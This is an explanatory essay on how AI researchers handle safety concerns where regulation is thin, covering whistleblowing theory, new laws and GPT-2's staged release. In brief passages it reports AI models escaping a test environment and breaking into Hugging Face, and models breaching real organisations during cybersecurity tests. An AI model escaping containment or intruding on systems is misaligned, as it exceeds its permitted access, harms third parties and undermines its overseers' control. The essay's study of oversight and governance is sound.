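# Safeguards and whistleblowing by AI researchers where formal rules are missing

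## Why AI risk falls to individual researchers

People who build artificial intelligence (AI) systems often see dangers in them before anyone else does, and many of those dangers break no law. Some have refused particular work, raised objections with their managers, organised with colleagues, resigned publicly, or gone to officials and journalists. Older professions have rules for much of this, but the rules in AI are recent and patchy, so a lot depends on what individual employees decide to do.

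Suppose an engineer works at a frontier developer, a company that trains the most capable AI models. The company plans eight weeks of safety tests for a new model, but then it moves the launch date up and managers stop the tests after six days. No law sets how long the tests must last. What can the engineer do?

The engineer in the example is hypothetical, but the problem looks fairly ordinary. In April 2025, City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push* relayed a Financial Times report that OpenAI was giving evaluators days to test new models, sometimes less than a week, compared with six months for GPT-4 in 2023. When the newsletter Obsolete asked about the report, a company spokesperson pointed to OpenAI's updated Preparedness Framework, its own document on testing and precautions. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), some testers similarly complained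 that they had days to study a model where they once had weeks. These testers spoke anonymously, and a shorter test isn't always worse, since a company can automate part of the work.

### Which rules apply to the engineer

An engineer in this position would first look for a normative framework, a set of binding or generally accepted rules (laws, professional codes, enforced standards) that establishes what a researcher must do and who decides. California has part of one in its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53). The act, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework stating the tests and precautions they will apply to their most capable models. These duties are in *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, which lists ten subjects the safety framework must address, including thresholds for catastrophic risk and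 the use of outside assessors, but sets no minimum length for a test. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, explained that the law lets each company choose its own standards and methods, then requires it to follow what it has published.

The engineer's case depends on how the company worded its framework. If the framework promised eight weeks of testing, stopping after six days is a violation. If it promised only testing appropriate to the risk, managers can argue that six days was appropriate, and the engineer has a concern but can't point to a violation. The company may also rewrite the promise, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

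A separate clause helps a little by requiring a large developer to publish a summary of its risk assessments by the time it releases a model. The developer also may not make materially false or misleading statements about whether it followed its framework, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. A company that cut its tests short and admitted it would therefore be in a stronger legal position than one that hid it, however limited the tests were.

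Whether a concern involves a legal violation also affects how safe it is to raise. Whistleblowing is an insider's disclosure of wrongdoing or serious danger, even if the danger is legal, to someone who may be able to act on it, but the law has tended to protect a narrower set of disclosures. According to LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, California's general whistleblower statute is the most important existing protection for staff at frontier companies, but it does not cover people who disclose a serious risk to public safety when nobody has broken a law. In *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) trace the 2024 "Right to Warn" letter from current and former OpenAI and Google DeepMind employees to the same gap.

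A researcher-led safeguard is a precaution that researchers adopt or demand without a rule requiring it. For example, an engineer might run missing tests anyway or refuse to sign off on the results. An institutional safeguard, such as an audit or a regulator, belongs to an organisation or the state and outlasts the people in it. Safety frameworks count as institutional, but they are weaker than that suggests because the company that has to obey the framework also writes it and can change it.

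An unhappy member of an organisation can try to change it from within or leave it. The usual terms for these options, voice and exit, come from the economist Albert Hirschman. An engineer who takes a concern to a manager uses voice, and one who quits uses exit. Resigning with a public explanation has elements of both. A whistleblower may have stayed in the organisation or left it.

### The comparison with medicine

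A researcher who came under the same pressure in a drug trial would have much more institutional support. An institutional review board, the committee that oversees research on human subjects, would have approved a protocol before the first patient enrolled, and nobody could normally drop its safety checks without returning to the board. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US medicines regulator, would also have had to allow the trial. The doctors involved would hold licences that a state medical board can revoke, which would give them a strong reason to refuse a bad order and a respectable explanation to give their boss.

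In the Stanford HAI interview *Rob Reich: AI Developers Need a Code of Responsible Conduct* (2022), the political philosopher Rob Reich compared AI development with medicine. He pointed out that every hospital has an ethics committee and nobody can invent a drug in a garage and try it on the neighbours, whereas AI developers could at the time train a model however they liked, deploy it and share it with bad actors without asking anyone. Reich attributed this partly to the age of computer science, which dates from the 1950s and 1960s. Its graduates became socially powerful only in the 2000s, so the field's professional ethics have had little time to mature.

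Companies already had codes of conduct in 2022, and Reich's objection to them still applies. A company's code covers only its own employees, so when it forbids a practice, someone at another company can still do it and cause the same harm. Corporate ethics standards "don't amount to much", he says, because society gains only if a rule becomes standard across the industry or every responsible researcher accepts it wherever they work.

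Reich's example of a real professional norm came from gene editing with CRISPR. Jennifer Doudna, one of the tool's inventors, woke from a nightmare asking what Hitler would have done with it. She helped to convene biomedical researchers and their professional societies, and they adopted a moratorium on editing human eggs, sperm and embryos. When a researcher later edited human embryos anyway, conferences disinvited him, journals would not publish him, and the Chinese government eventually imprisoned him. Reich then asked whether anyone could name an AI scientist who had been expelled from the field in that way because of a model they built. In his experience almost nobody could. He imagined a model that predicts from a face whether a person will commit a crime, which he considered the equivalent of phrenology, and guessed that building it would not hurt its maker's career.

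The argument about company codes is strongest for practices that anyone can copy. Only a handful of companies train frontier models, so restraint by one of them probably matters more than Reich allows, at least until a rival catches up. The CRISPR case only partly supports relying on professional norms, since the moratorium did not stop the experiment and a state imposed the harshest penalty. But scientists recognised the breach immediately because they had already agreed on what was off limits. The engineer has no such agreement to cite, so colleagues could honestly disagree about whether six days of testing is misconduct.

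Reich doubted that AI could adopt medicine's norms unchanged. A review board protects identifiable people who enrol in a study, whereas a frontier model could harm people outside any study. He wanted prominent AI scientists to speak up for a shared code, outside auditors to hold companies to account, and some equivalent of the review board. Stanford ran a small version called the Ethics and Society Review, in which a panel from fields such as anthropology, medicine and philosophy reviewed applications for certain grants. This covers academics seeking university funding, but not engineers at companies.

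### What insiders know that outsiders don't

Missing rules put more weight on individual employees because outsiders mostly can't see what employees see. Coventry University's *AI Whistleblowers* (2026) gives the example of Meta's chatbot. Journalists at several outlets had reported troubling conversations, but outsiders couldn't tell whether these came from a malfunction or a policy, and people took the bot to be glitchy. Then Reuters reported on a leaked internal document, which showed that Meta's standards permitted "romantic" and "sensual" chats with children and that legal, public policy and engineering staff had approved those standards.

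Officials, too, can be left to learn of AI incidents from company announcements. In July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Gao Ya (2026) reports in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, written for the Chinese outlet Yicai, that Brando Benifei, who steered the EU's AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the incident from a company blog post.

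Outside evaluators can test the models, but only on terms the companies set. Axios reported that testers often share a single connection with a usage cap and reach the cap before they can run large evaluations. Companies grant even this access voluntarily. "As a result, you have to stay on their good side," said Lawrence Chan, formerly of the evaluation group METR. Employees don't need to be invited in this way, though they depend on the company for their salaries.

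AI companies also have more expertise than the public bodies that oversee them. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, Singer and colleagues, 2026) describes SB 53 as a law that lets companies design their own risk management, because they hold much of the relevant technical knowledge, while public bodies check their claims. Such checks require staff, and the EU's model evaluation unit had 36 people when the EU was about to gain its enforcement powers (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). SB 53 also allows companies to redact parts of what they publish to protect trade secrets or security, provided that they describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns permit.

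The Coventry researchers conclude that whistleblowers are "regulators of last resort" and the only people who can govern AI in real time. "Only" is too strong, because companies sometimes disclose their own failures. For example, Anthropic announced on July 30, 2026 that three of its Claude models had breached real organisations during cybersecurity tests, according to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026).

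Insiders also have a limited view of their company's safety work. A former OpenAI employee told Obsolete that details of safety procedures were "very siloed" even for staff, and that it was never really possible to tell what the company had promised or whether anyone had done it. The engineer could easily know that the tests stopped but not whether another team had done equivalent testing.

### How far the gap had closed by December 2026

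Reich's description of a developer who answers to nobody is partly out of date. Besides California's law, Tam's *United States: Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements* (2026) lists New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, an Illinois law that requires annual independent audits from 2028, and a narrower Connecticut law on internal risk reporting and whistleblower protection.

The EU has gone further. Since August 2, 2026, its AI Office has had the power to request technical documents from providers of general-purpose AI (GPAI) models, run its own evaluations, demand corrective steps and issue fines (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026). The office sent its first formal requests on August 29, some of them about safety and independent external evaluations, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of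 EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. It also runs an anonymous reporting tool for engineers, contractors and compliance staff. So if the engineer's model is on sale in Europe, an official with legal powers can now ask how the company tested it. The EU's voluntary *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) is the closest thing to a shared code, and it includes a provision against retaliation toward people who take information about systemic risks to the authorities. But its signatories are companies, and it creates no duties for researchers as a profession.

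Federal arrangements in the United States remain formally voluntary. An executive order of June 2, 2026 set up a scheme that could give the government access to frontier models for up to 30 days before release, according to Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026). Alston & Bird's *New executive order promotes AI innovation while strengthening cybersecurity defenses* stresses that the order disclaims any authority to create licensing or permit requirements for AI models. In September, six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a White House accord that promises internal controls, outside auditors and board oversight. The accord carries no penalties and names no agency to supervise it, according to National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord*. On December 3, the participating companies agreed to hire their auditors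 by the end of the month and to have minimum internal standards by January 31, 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. Those standards might eventually address how long a test should last.

Members of Congress have proposed stronger rules, but none have passed. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) count three serious bills on frontier AI. One of them, the MONITOR Act, would require government approval before a company releases an advanced model. They say this would in effect formalise what the administration already does, so practice may be stricter than the text of the June order. A separate bill to protect AI whistleblowers is also pending, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

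Even the MONITOR Act would license models and leave the people who build them alone. No AI researcher needs a licence to practise, so nobody can lose one. The field has no common code with penalties for breaking it. And the new laws still have little to offer someone who sees a danger that breaks no rule, which is where the engineer stands if the company worded its framework loosely. Five routes remain open, in rough order from the least public to the most:

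1. Limit one's own work, for instance by declining to sign off on the shortened tests.
2. Raise an internal challenge, meaning an objection inside the organisation, through a manager or a formal channel.
3. Organise with colleagues, so that the objection no longer comes from one person.
4. Resign and explain the reasons in public.
5. Take information to officials or journalists. (A confidential report to a regulator may attract less notice than a public resignation, but it carries inside information out of the company.)

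## How researchers judge whether they are responsible and should act

Before choosing any of these routes, the engineer has to decide whether the shortened tests are their responsibility. Perhaps forty people worked on the tests. An executive moved up the launch date because a rival was about to release something similar, so a manager stopped the tests early. If the model later helps someone cause a disaster, each of these people can say, fairly truthfully, that it would have happened without them.

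In 1980, the political theorist Dennis Thompson described the problem of many hands, the difficulty of holding any one person responsible for an outcome to which many contributed. In the strict form of the problem, it's reasonable to blame the group as a whole, but no member meets the usual conditions for blame, which are causing the harm freely and knowingly. Software makes the problem worse because there may be nobody who understands the whole system or could list everyone who worked on it. In Maastricht University's *AI's moral architects*, the AI ethicist Tricia Griffin gives the example of the Dutch child benefit scandal, in which an algorithm rated single mothers and people with foreign-sounding names as more likely to commit fraud. The scandal brought down the government, but Griffin says nobody even thought of including the developers in the debate about it.

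### Blame for the past and responsibility for the future

The engineer's model hasn't harmed anyone yet, so forward-looking responsibility may be more relevant than blame. Philosophers use this term for a duty to bring about or prevent something that hasn't happened. A person can have this duty without having caused anything. For example, someone who sees a stranger fall in the street ought to help because they are there and can. The duty arises from a person's capacity (skill or knowledge) and position, but they also need some real influence, since nobody can have a duty to prevent what they can't affect.

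AI experts have plenty of both capacity and position, because they know how the systems work and can change them before anyone else has used them. Laypeople mostly have to take a developer's word that nobody could have foreseen a side effect, which would make ignorance a convenient excuse. The argument for expert responsibility therefore includes a duty to make a reasonable effort to foresee harm, even where the law and managers don't ask for it. Experts need to do this to avoid both recklessness, which is knowing about an unjustified risk and going ahead, and negligence, which is failing to think about a risk they should have known about.

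This covers systems that work as designed. For example, a recommender algorithm that keeps people on a platform by showing them more of what they already like may give them the impression that everybody agrees with them.

The philosopher Heather Douglas argues that scientists are responsible for the foreseeable consequences of being wrong, so they need more certainty when an error would do more damage. This applies directly to the engineer, because signing off on a model amounts to claiming that it is safe enough to release. Six days of testing might be enough to support the claim that the model rarely insults its users, but much too little to support the claim that it won't help anyone make a pathogen.

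The argument has limits, though, because it's unfair to expect someone who writes one component to foresee what the whole system will do to society. AI experts know far more collectively than individually, so it makes more sense to give the duty to the profession. But a group can carry out a duty only if it can make joint decisions, as companies and states do, and AI researchers have no body that decides for them. There is also a democratic worry, since being able to steer a technology doesn't give anyone the right to choose its direction, and most people would not want engineers quietly building their own values into products. Researchers are left with a fairly modest duty to find out about dangers and tell the people who are entitled to decide. How much an employee must sacrifice to do so remains an open question.

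### What researchers accept and what they pass on

A philosopher and two sociologists at a German research cluster tried to find out how far AI researchers accept this. They held seven focus groups over Zoom with 21 colleagues who did basic research on intelligence, mostly in computer vision and robotics. The participants came from eight of the cluster's roughly 40 projects and ranged from doctoral students to professors. Each group had two to four people and talked for about 90 minutes. The interviewers then marked every remark about responsibility in the transcripts and sorted the remarks into themes.

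When the interviewers asked about the best possible outcome of a project, participants tended to describe better models or less tedious experiments and rarely mentioned society. A professor working on robots, asked about their role in making AI beneficial, claimed to have "absolutely none". Several participants thought that misuse was bound to happen. One of them, also a professor, cited Friedrich Dürrenmatt's play *The Physicists* and argued that if 99 of 100 scientists refuse to do something harmful, the hundredth will do it anyway. Participants passed responsibility to companies, governments, the media and whoever uses published results.

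The researchers' reasons for not being responsible changed with the stage of the work. Early in a project, they said it was too soon to know whether any harm would result, and after publication they said they could no longer control how the results were used. If both reasons are right, a researcher is never responsible for the consequences.

They did accept duties about their own conduct, such as working hard, publishing openly and treating experimental subjects properly. A few accepted wider duties. A professor worried that research on recognising faces and emotions would make state surveillance "more perfect", and thought individual choices still mattered, just as giving up driving does. A postdoctoral colleague replied that it was better for universities to do this research than to leave it to social media companies.

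The interviewers were colleagues of the participants, students spoke in front of their supervisors, and the findings come from a single institution, so they may not apply elsewhere. The excuse that it's too early to tell is also much weaker at a frontier developer, which may release a model within months of training it. But people also pass responsibility along outside basic research. In *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, 27 AI engineers from industry, academia and open-source projects often regarded the questions in responsible-AI guidelines as outside their power or responsibility. They built systems from modules that many other people had already worked on. The picture is somewhat better in medicine. In 40 interviews with American developers of predictive tools for health care, 70% of participants said something that indicated moral engagement.

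### Four excuses

Griffin and two colleagues, Brian Green and Jos Welie, are less forgiving. They argue in *Excuses, excuses* (2025) that companies have let developers be unthinking about their own role, and that this is morally unjustifiable. Devdiscourse's *‘Problem of many hands’ shields AI developers from blame* (2025) summarises the four excuses they reject:

| Excuse | What developers say | The reply |
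|---|---|---|
| Intention | They answer only for the intended use. | Someone who foresees misuse should at least design against it. |
| Ignorance | Nobody can predict how others will use a system. | Developers select and refine the data, so they are the best placed to predict it. |
| Compulsion | The company told them to do it. | They still choose parameters and performance thresholds. |
| Inevitability | The harm comes with progress. | An expected harm is a reason to prepare for it. |

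The replies to the excuses about intention and ignorance seem right, at least for harms that a competent person would think of. The reply to the excuse about inevitability is weaker, because that excuse has a stronger version. An engineer might agree that people should prepare for the harm but still say that refusing to help would change nothing, since the company would give the work to someone else. This matters for forward-looking responsibility, which requires influence over the outcome. But it would excuse the engineer only from refusing, and the engineer might still influence the outcome by warning people.

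Whether compulsion is a good excuse depends on the workplace. For a doctoral thesis, *A showing of hands* (2025), Griffin interviewed developers in several countries and asked 37 of them in 2022 whether they could pause a project or pull a component from production to investigate a possible harm. Seventeen said they could, thirteen said they could only take the matter to a manager, and seven said they had no such authority. All of them had agreed to talk about ethics, so they may have been more thoughtful than most developers, but they didn't necessarily have more authority.

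Griffin and colleagues place only part of the responsibility on the individual. They borrow three conditions for moral agency from the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre: people must see themselves as more than their job, have a community that scrutinises their choices, and work somewhere that lets them act on their conclusions. Many developers see themselves as more than their job but lack such a community and workplace. Some resort to what Griffin calls malicious compliance, which means deliberately doing a bad job or telling the boss that an unethical request isn't technically feasible. Griffin would leave legal liability with companies or their chief executives, and ask developers to account for the choices they personally made.

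### Whether to look at individuals at all

The philosopher Rainer Mühlhoff argues in *Manifesto for a Power-Aware Ethics of AI* that ethics should stop treating moral choices as mainly individual. Many harms from AI come from the combined effects of business models, investors' interests and the habits of millions of users, and each contribution may look harmless or even sensible on its own. The important ethical decisions are therefore political, such as whether a society wants to let a company build a particular system. On this view, an engineer's private agonising distracts from the better question of why a company can decide by itself how long to test its systems.

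This disagreement predates modern AI. *NASA Virtue Ethics* (2020) describes one camp in engineering ethics that thinks it's futile to expect engineers and managers to be moral heroes, so it wants organisations to build structures in which people will behave ethically. The opposing camp accepts the same facts about large organisations but concludes that they make individual accountability more important, because otherwise everyone can hide behind collective responsibility.

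One reply to the structural objection is that institutions act only through people. People have to run the tests that a safety framework promises and notice when the tests stop. Mühlhoff concedes a version of this, accepting that an ethics would be fruitless without human readers who can make a difference and take responsibility.

Santa Clara University's *Occidental Engineering Case Study Part 7* uses the 1986 loss of the space shuttle Challenger to show that individuals and their organizations influence each other. Roger Boisjoly, an engineer at Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's booster rockets, knew of the risk to the astronauts and wanted to protect them, but he could do nothing effective without violating what he saw as his obligations to his employer. More responsive managers, or a different procedure for raising safety concerns, might have prevented the deaths.

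The structural view is probably right about remedies, since a decent rule on testing time would do more than many conscientious engineers. But the view gives less help to someone who has to decide this week whether to act. Even good rules tend to depend on insiders, because regulators need some idea of what to ask for.

### When whistleblowing is permitted and when it is required

The best-known test for whistleblowing comes from the business ethicist Richard De George, whose own wording appears in University of Arkansas' *DeGeorge's Conditions*. De George thought that engineers may go public about the safety of a product if three conditions hold:

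1. The product will do serious and considerable harm.
2. They have made their concerns known to their superiors.
3. They got no satisfaction and exhausted the channels inside the company, including the board of directors.

Going public becomes an obligation if two more conditions hold:

4. They have documented evidence that would convince a reasonable, impartial observer.
5. They have good reason to believe that going public will prevent the harm at reasonable cost.

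The wording of the conditions for whistleblowing varies. TU Delft's *When is whistle blowing morally required?* does not require employees to exhaust all internal channels, only to use as many as are reasonable given the danger and their own safety. In *Corporate whistleblowing*, Novakovic (2023) lists documented evidence of a "serious and likely" danger among the conditions for permissible whistleblowing.

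The conditions don't require a broken law, so a legal danger can qualify. Uncertain harm is harder to fit in. Suppose the engineer believes that the model has a 1% chance of contributing to an attack that kills a million people. The expected toll is 10,000 deaths, which is far worse than most product scandals. But De George wrote about harm that a product *will* do, and this model probably won't do any. If the condition requires probable harm, almost no catastrophic risk would qualify until it was too late. Expected harm seems the better reading, since few people would criticise an engineer for reporting a 1% chance that a dam will collapse. But this reading is easy to abuse, because anyone can multiply a made-up probability by an enormous number and conclude that they have permission to blow the whistle.

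The evidence condition creates a different difficulty, because the engineer's complaint is that the evidence doesn't exist. Documents can prove that managers stopped the tests after six days, but they can't show what the remaining seven weeks would have found. An impartial observer might agree that the process was bad and still not know whether the model is dangerous. Under Novakovic's version, even proof of a 1% risk wouldn't meet the condition, because the harm would still be unlikely.

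Trying every internal channel may also take longer than the time left before launch. TU Delft's version handles this reasonably well, because under it a company can't block a disclosure just by being slow.

Prevention used to be the hardest condition to satisfy when the danger was legal, because publicity might embarrass the company without giving anyone the power to stop it. The new European and Californian rules have partly changed this. But if the company worded its framework loosely and sells the model only in the United States, the engineer still can't report to an official who clearly has the power to halt the release. De George's test would then probably permit disclosure if expected harm counts, but would rarely require it.

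The philosopher Michael Davis argued in *Some Paradoxes of Whistleblowing* (1996) that theories like De George's don't match what actual whistleblowers do. Ordinary morality requires people to rescue strangers when doing so takes little sacrifice, but whistleblowers often sacrifice a great deal. Many reveal wrongs that involve no harm in the usual sense, and they often fail to prevent anything. Boisjoly testified to a presidential commission after the Challenger astronauts had died, so his testimony couldn't have saved them. A false record of the disaster would have been wrong, but it would be a stretch to call it a harm. Defenders of De George reply that Davis misread both the theory and the Challenger case.

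Davis based the duty on complicity instead. Whistleblowers are generally "deeply involved in the activity they reveal", as he puts it in a passage that Oxford University Press' *Whistleblowing* quotes. On his account, people must disclose what they know when all of the following are true:

- They learned it through their work for a legitimate organisation that they joined voluntarily.
- They believe that the organisation is engaged in serious moral wrongdoing.
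- They believe that their own work will contribute to the wrong unless they speak.
- Both beliefs are justified and true.

*Speaking Truth to Power?* (Jing, 2023) describes a view that complicity is wrong in itself, whatever the consequences of the wrongdoing.

Davis's account works better when outcomes are uncertain. Exposing millions of people to a serious risk without asking them can be wrong even if nothing happens, just as drunk driving is wrong even when the driver gets home safely. The account can apply even if the release is legal and no official could stop it. But without an agreed standard for testing, people can dispute whether the company did anything seriously wrong. Davis requires the engineer's belief that it did to be true, so the engineer can't be sure that the duty exists.

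The complicity test also gives odd results about who has a duty to speak. The engineer who ran the tests has one, but an accountant who finds the same memo may not, because the accountant's work has little to do with the wrong. Someone who refused to work on the model from the start might have no duty either, and it's unclear how much of the duty remains for people who resign, as some AI researchers have. *Silence as complicity and action as silence* offers a broader account, in which a person obliged to report a colleague's misconduct becomes complicit by keeping quiet. That could make the accountant complicit too, but the account then needs some limit, or it would include everyone who heard about the tests.

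Jing also describes the approach of Emanuela Ceva and Michele Bocchiola, who regard whistleblowing as part of how an organisation corrects itself. On their view, reporting that safety tests were incomplete would be part of a tester's job and would not require heroism. Jing objects that this works only in organisations that are already fairly open, where the engineer would have the least trouble.

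### The unilateralist's curse

De George and Davis both describe one person deciding, but in practice several people may know the same thing, and any of them can call a journalist. The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg named the resulting problem the unilateralist's curse. When any member of a group can act alone, and each may misjudge the value of the action, it will happen more often than it should. The German professor's remark about the hundredth scientist describes the same kind of situation.

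Suppose disclosure would be a mistake because another team has already run equivalent tests and the leaked details would help attackers. Twenty people know that the tests stopped, and each has a 5% chance of wrongly judging disclosure worthwhile. The chance that all twenty stay silent is 0.95^20, or about 36%, so the chance that at least one discloses is about 64%. This can happen even if all twenty are careful and well-meaning. Whistleblowers do usually seem to have good motives. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies* (2026) found at least partly moral motives in 87% or more of its cases.

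Now suppose that disclosure is warranted, only three people know enough to make it, and fear for their jobs leaves each with a 5% chance of speaking up. The chance that at least one of them does is 1 − 0.95^3, or about 14%, so in about six cases out of seven the public would not find out.

The formula is the same in both cases, so the curse is not by itself a reason to stay silent. The outcome depends on how many people know, and how likely each is to speak when they should and when they shouldn't. Companies that divide safety work into small, separate teams move closer to the three-person case.

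One response is for people to disclose only if a colleague has independently reached the same conclusion. With the same 5% chance per person, the results are:

| People who know | At least one would disclose | At least two would disclose |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 64% | 26% |
| 3 | 14% | 0.7% |

If twenty people know about a possible danger, waiting for a second person before disclosing it more than halves the risk of a mistaken disclosure. But if only three people know, and they are frightened, waiting makes it almost certain that a real danger will go unreported. Waiting is therefore a sensible precaution only when many people have the information.

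These figures assume that each person decides independently, which is unlikely inside a company, where colleagues read the same memos and fear the same manager. If colleagues always made the same choice, the chance of at least one disclosure would be 5%, whether three people knew or twenty. Real cases probably lie in between, so 64% and 14% are both likely to be too high.

Talking to colleagues also changes the individual probabilities. One of them might know about the other team's tests and correct the engineer's mistake before it did any damage. But discussion makes people's judgements less independent, and members of a group can persuade each other to stay silent as easily as to raise an alarm. It may also alert a manager who wants the concern dropped.

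The engineer could also treat other people's silence as evidence. If nineteen colleagues know the same facts and none has spoken, perhaps they have good reasons. But their silence is much weaker evidence that everything is fine if they could lose their jobs for speaking. Suppose that, because of this risk, each would speak with 5% probability if disclosure were warranted and 1% if it weren't. The chance that all nineteen stay silent is then about 38% if disclosure is warranted and 83% if it isn't, so their silence cuts the odds that it is warranted by a little more than half. If speaking were safe, and each would do it half the time when disclosure was warranted, the chance of nineteen silences in that case would be about one in 500,000, and the engineer should almost certainly defer to them.

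The curse also matters most for actions that nobody can undo, such as leaking a document. An engineer who wrongly declines to sign off on the tests, by contrast, has probably caused a delay and some awkwardness, and someone can still explain what the engineer missed.

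## Limits researchers place on their own work

The least public of the engineer's five routes is to limit their own work, for example by declining to sign off on the shortened tests. Some AI researchers have gone further, by holding back finished models or leaving a field. Others have kept quiet about a flaw in someone else's system until its maker could fix it. Researchers control only their own contribution, so the effect of limiting it depends heavily on whether others can and will supply the same thing.

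### The staged release of GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI, then a small research lab, announced a language model called GPT-2. It withheld the full model, the training code and the dataset, but published a paper and a much smaller version. The full model had 1.5 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training, and was trained to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) gives the lab's reasons for withholding it, including fears that people would use the model to write misleading news and impersonate others online.

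OpenAI called this decision an experiment, said it wasn't sure the decision was right, and admitted that other researchers could reproduce the results. It hoped that few organisations would do so at first, giving the field time to discuss publication norms, as biotechnology and cybersecurity had long done.

*Keeping AI away from the bad guys* (Axios, 2019) found no earlier case of a major research organisation citing safety as its reason for keeping AI work secret, as OpenAI did when it withheld GPT-2. Many researchers were unimpressed. *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* (Howard, 2019) summarised a common academic complaint that OpenAI had no reason to withhold the model except to generate hype, though Howard thought the lab had done the right thing and explained it poorly. François Chollet, who created the Keras software library, called the decision a fear-mongering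 publicity stunt, according to VentureBeat.

OpenAI let reporters try a model that it withheld from other scientists, which made the charge that it was seeking publicity easier to believe. The decision to withhold the model could still have been sensible, even if it attracted publicity. Sam Bowman, a professor at New York University, thought it would slow down researchers without any real long-term effect on safety, a criticism that later events could test.

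In May OpenAI switched to what it called staged release, which meant publishing larger versions over time and studying the effects of each before releasing the next.

| 2019 | Largest public version | What OpenAI reported |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million parameters | It feared misuse of the full model. |
| May | 355 million | Many others could already train a model this capable. |
| August | 774 million | It had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. |
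| November | 1.5 billion | It had seen no strong evidence of misuse. |

Outside partners studied the full GPT-2 model before its release. People in a Cornell study rated the credibility of its text 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the version half its size. OpenAI took the small difference as a reason to release the full model, since doing so seemed to add little risk. A team at the Middlebury Institute found that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda for four ideologies. OpenAI also built a detector that caught about 95% of the full model's output, but considered it too inaccurate to use alone.

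By then the full model was already available elsewhere. In August, Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues described in *OpenGPT-2* how two master's students with no experience in language modelling had replicated it with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing and put their copy online. They argued that OpenAI's strategy relied on the model being hard to replicate, which it wasn't, and that defenders needed large models to detect machine-written text.

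Connor Leahy, who had trained a copy of GPT-2, decided not to release it. He explained in *Addendum* that his copy was much weaker than OpenAI's. It scored 109 on a standard test of predicting text, where lower is better, and GPT-2 scored 8.6. But he thought the faults were easy to fix and that someone could use his model as a shortcut to a stronger one. Several groups had copies, and any one of them could make the model public on its own, which is an example of the unilateralist's curse.

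Bowman was mostly right about GPT-2. The delay lasted about six months before outsiders released a comparable model, and the lack of misuse doesn't show that the delay helped, because GPT-2 may have been too unreliable to be worth misusing. *GPT-2 five years later* (Willison, 2024) quotes an essay looking back on the decision by Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director at the time, who thought people can be right about what will happen and still have little chance of getting the timing right. By 2024 anyone could train a model of GPT-2's class for about $20.

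The staged release did better as a precedent. OpenAI reported that the company Hugging Face, and a team from the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington, had adopted similar staged releases. Chip Huyen, an engineer at Nvidia, said in MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) that she didn't think staging was much use for work so easy to replicate, but she expected people on later projects to see it as an option.

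A staged release can also fail if someone leaks the model. In 2022 Stability AI let people use its image generator Stable Diffusion on a hosted service before publishing the weights (the learned numbers people need to run the model themselves). According to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), someone leaked the weights after 12 days.

### Withholding when secrecy is normal

OpenAI's decision was controversial because AI researchers usually published everything. Leading companies have since stopped doing that, mostly for commercial reasons. According to Fortune (2026), Google DeepMind introduced a tougher internal review and a six-month embargo for some strategically sensitive papers in 2025, so that competitors wouldn't benefit from them. In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, 2025), developers' average score for openness fell from 58 out of 100 to 40 in a year.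 Part of the fall may be due to the new indicators and several companies added to the index.

In 2019, the awkward request for a conscientious researcher was to withhold research, while today it may be to publish a finding about a danger that the company would prefer to keep private. Managers decide in either case. Researchers' main leverage is that strict publication rules may drive them away, and analysts quoted by Fortune suspect that DeepMind's rules made it less attractive to research-minded staff.

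Companies also stage access to their most capable models, although they now choose the first users individually. In October 2026 Google initially limited Gemini 4 Argon to selected cybersecurity workers, according to Xataka's *Google ha presentado Gemini 4 pero casi nadie puede usarlo* (2026). Anthropic similarly staged access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that was very good at finding software flaws. Trump, Groff-Vindman and Cummings (2026) report in *The time window before biological AI spreads* that Anthropic gave it first to about 50 partners, who found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and then to about 150 more organisations.

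This delay was more useful than GPT-2's because the partners could repair software before attackers had the same tool. Trump and colleagues think a pause matters only if people fix problems during it. They want developers to name the tested capability that triggers a pause, write down what would end it, and let independent auditors check. Otherwise the pause could become a "moat" that protects the company from competition. Xataka complains that outsiders can't audit the criteria companies use now. The voluntary US scheme for early government access does little to solve this, and Trump and colleagues consider its 30-day period a poor guide to whether biological defences are ready.

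Withholding a model from the public also doesn't stop its developer from using it. In the interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), 20 participants gave a clear view on what companies would do with models capable of AI research. Half expected companies to keep them internal, and only 20% expected a public release. One participant called keeping models internal a big risk factor because outsiders would have less information. In November 2026, staff at Anthropic and OpenAI were debating whether to keep future models for internal use, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models*. An Anthropic spokesperson said that doing so would not make a model safe. Models can do harm during testing, as in July, when OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face.

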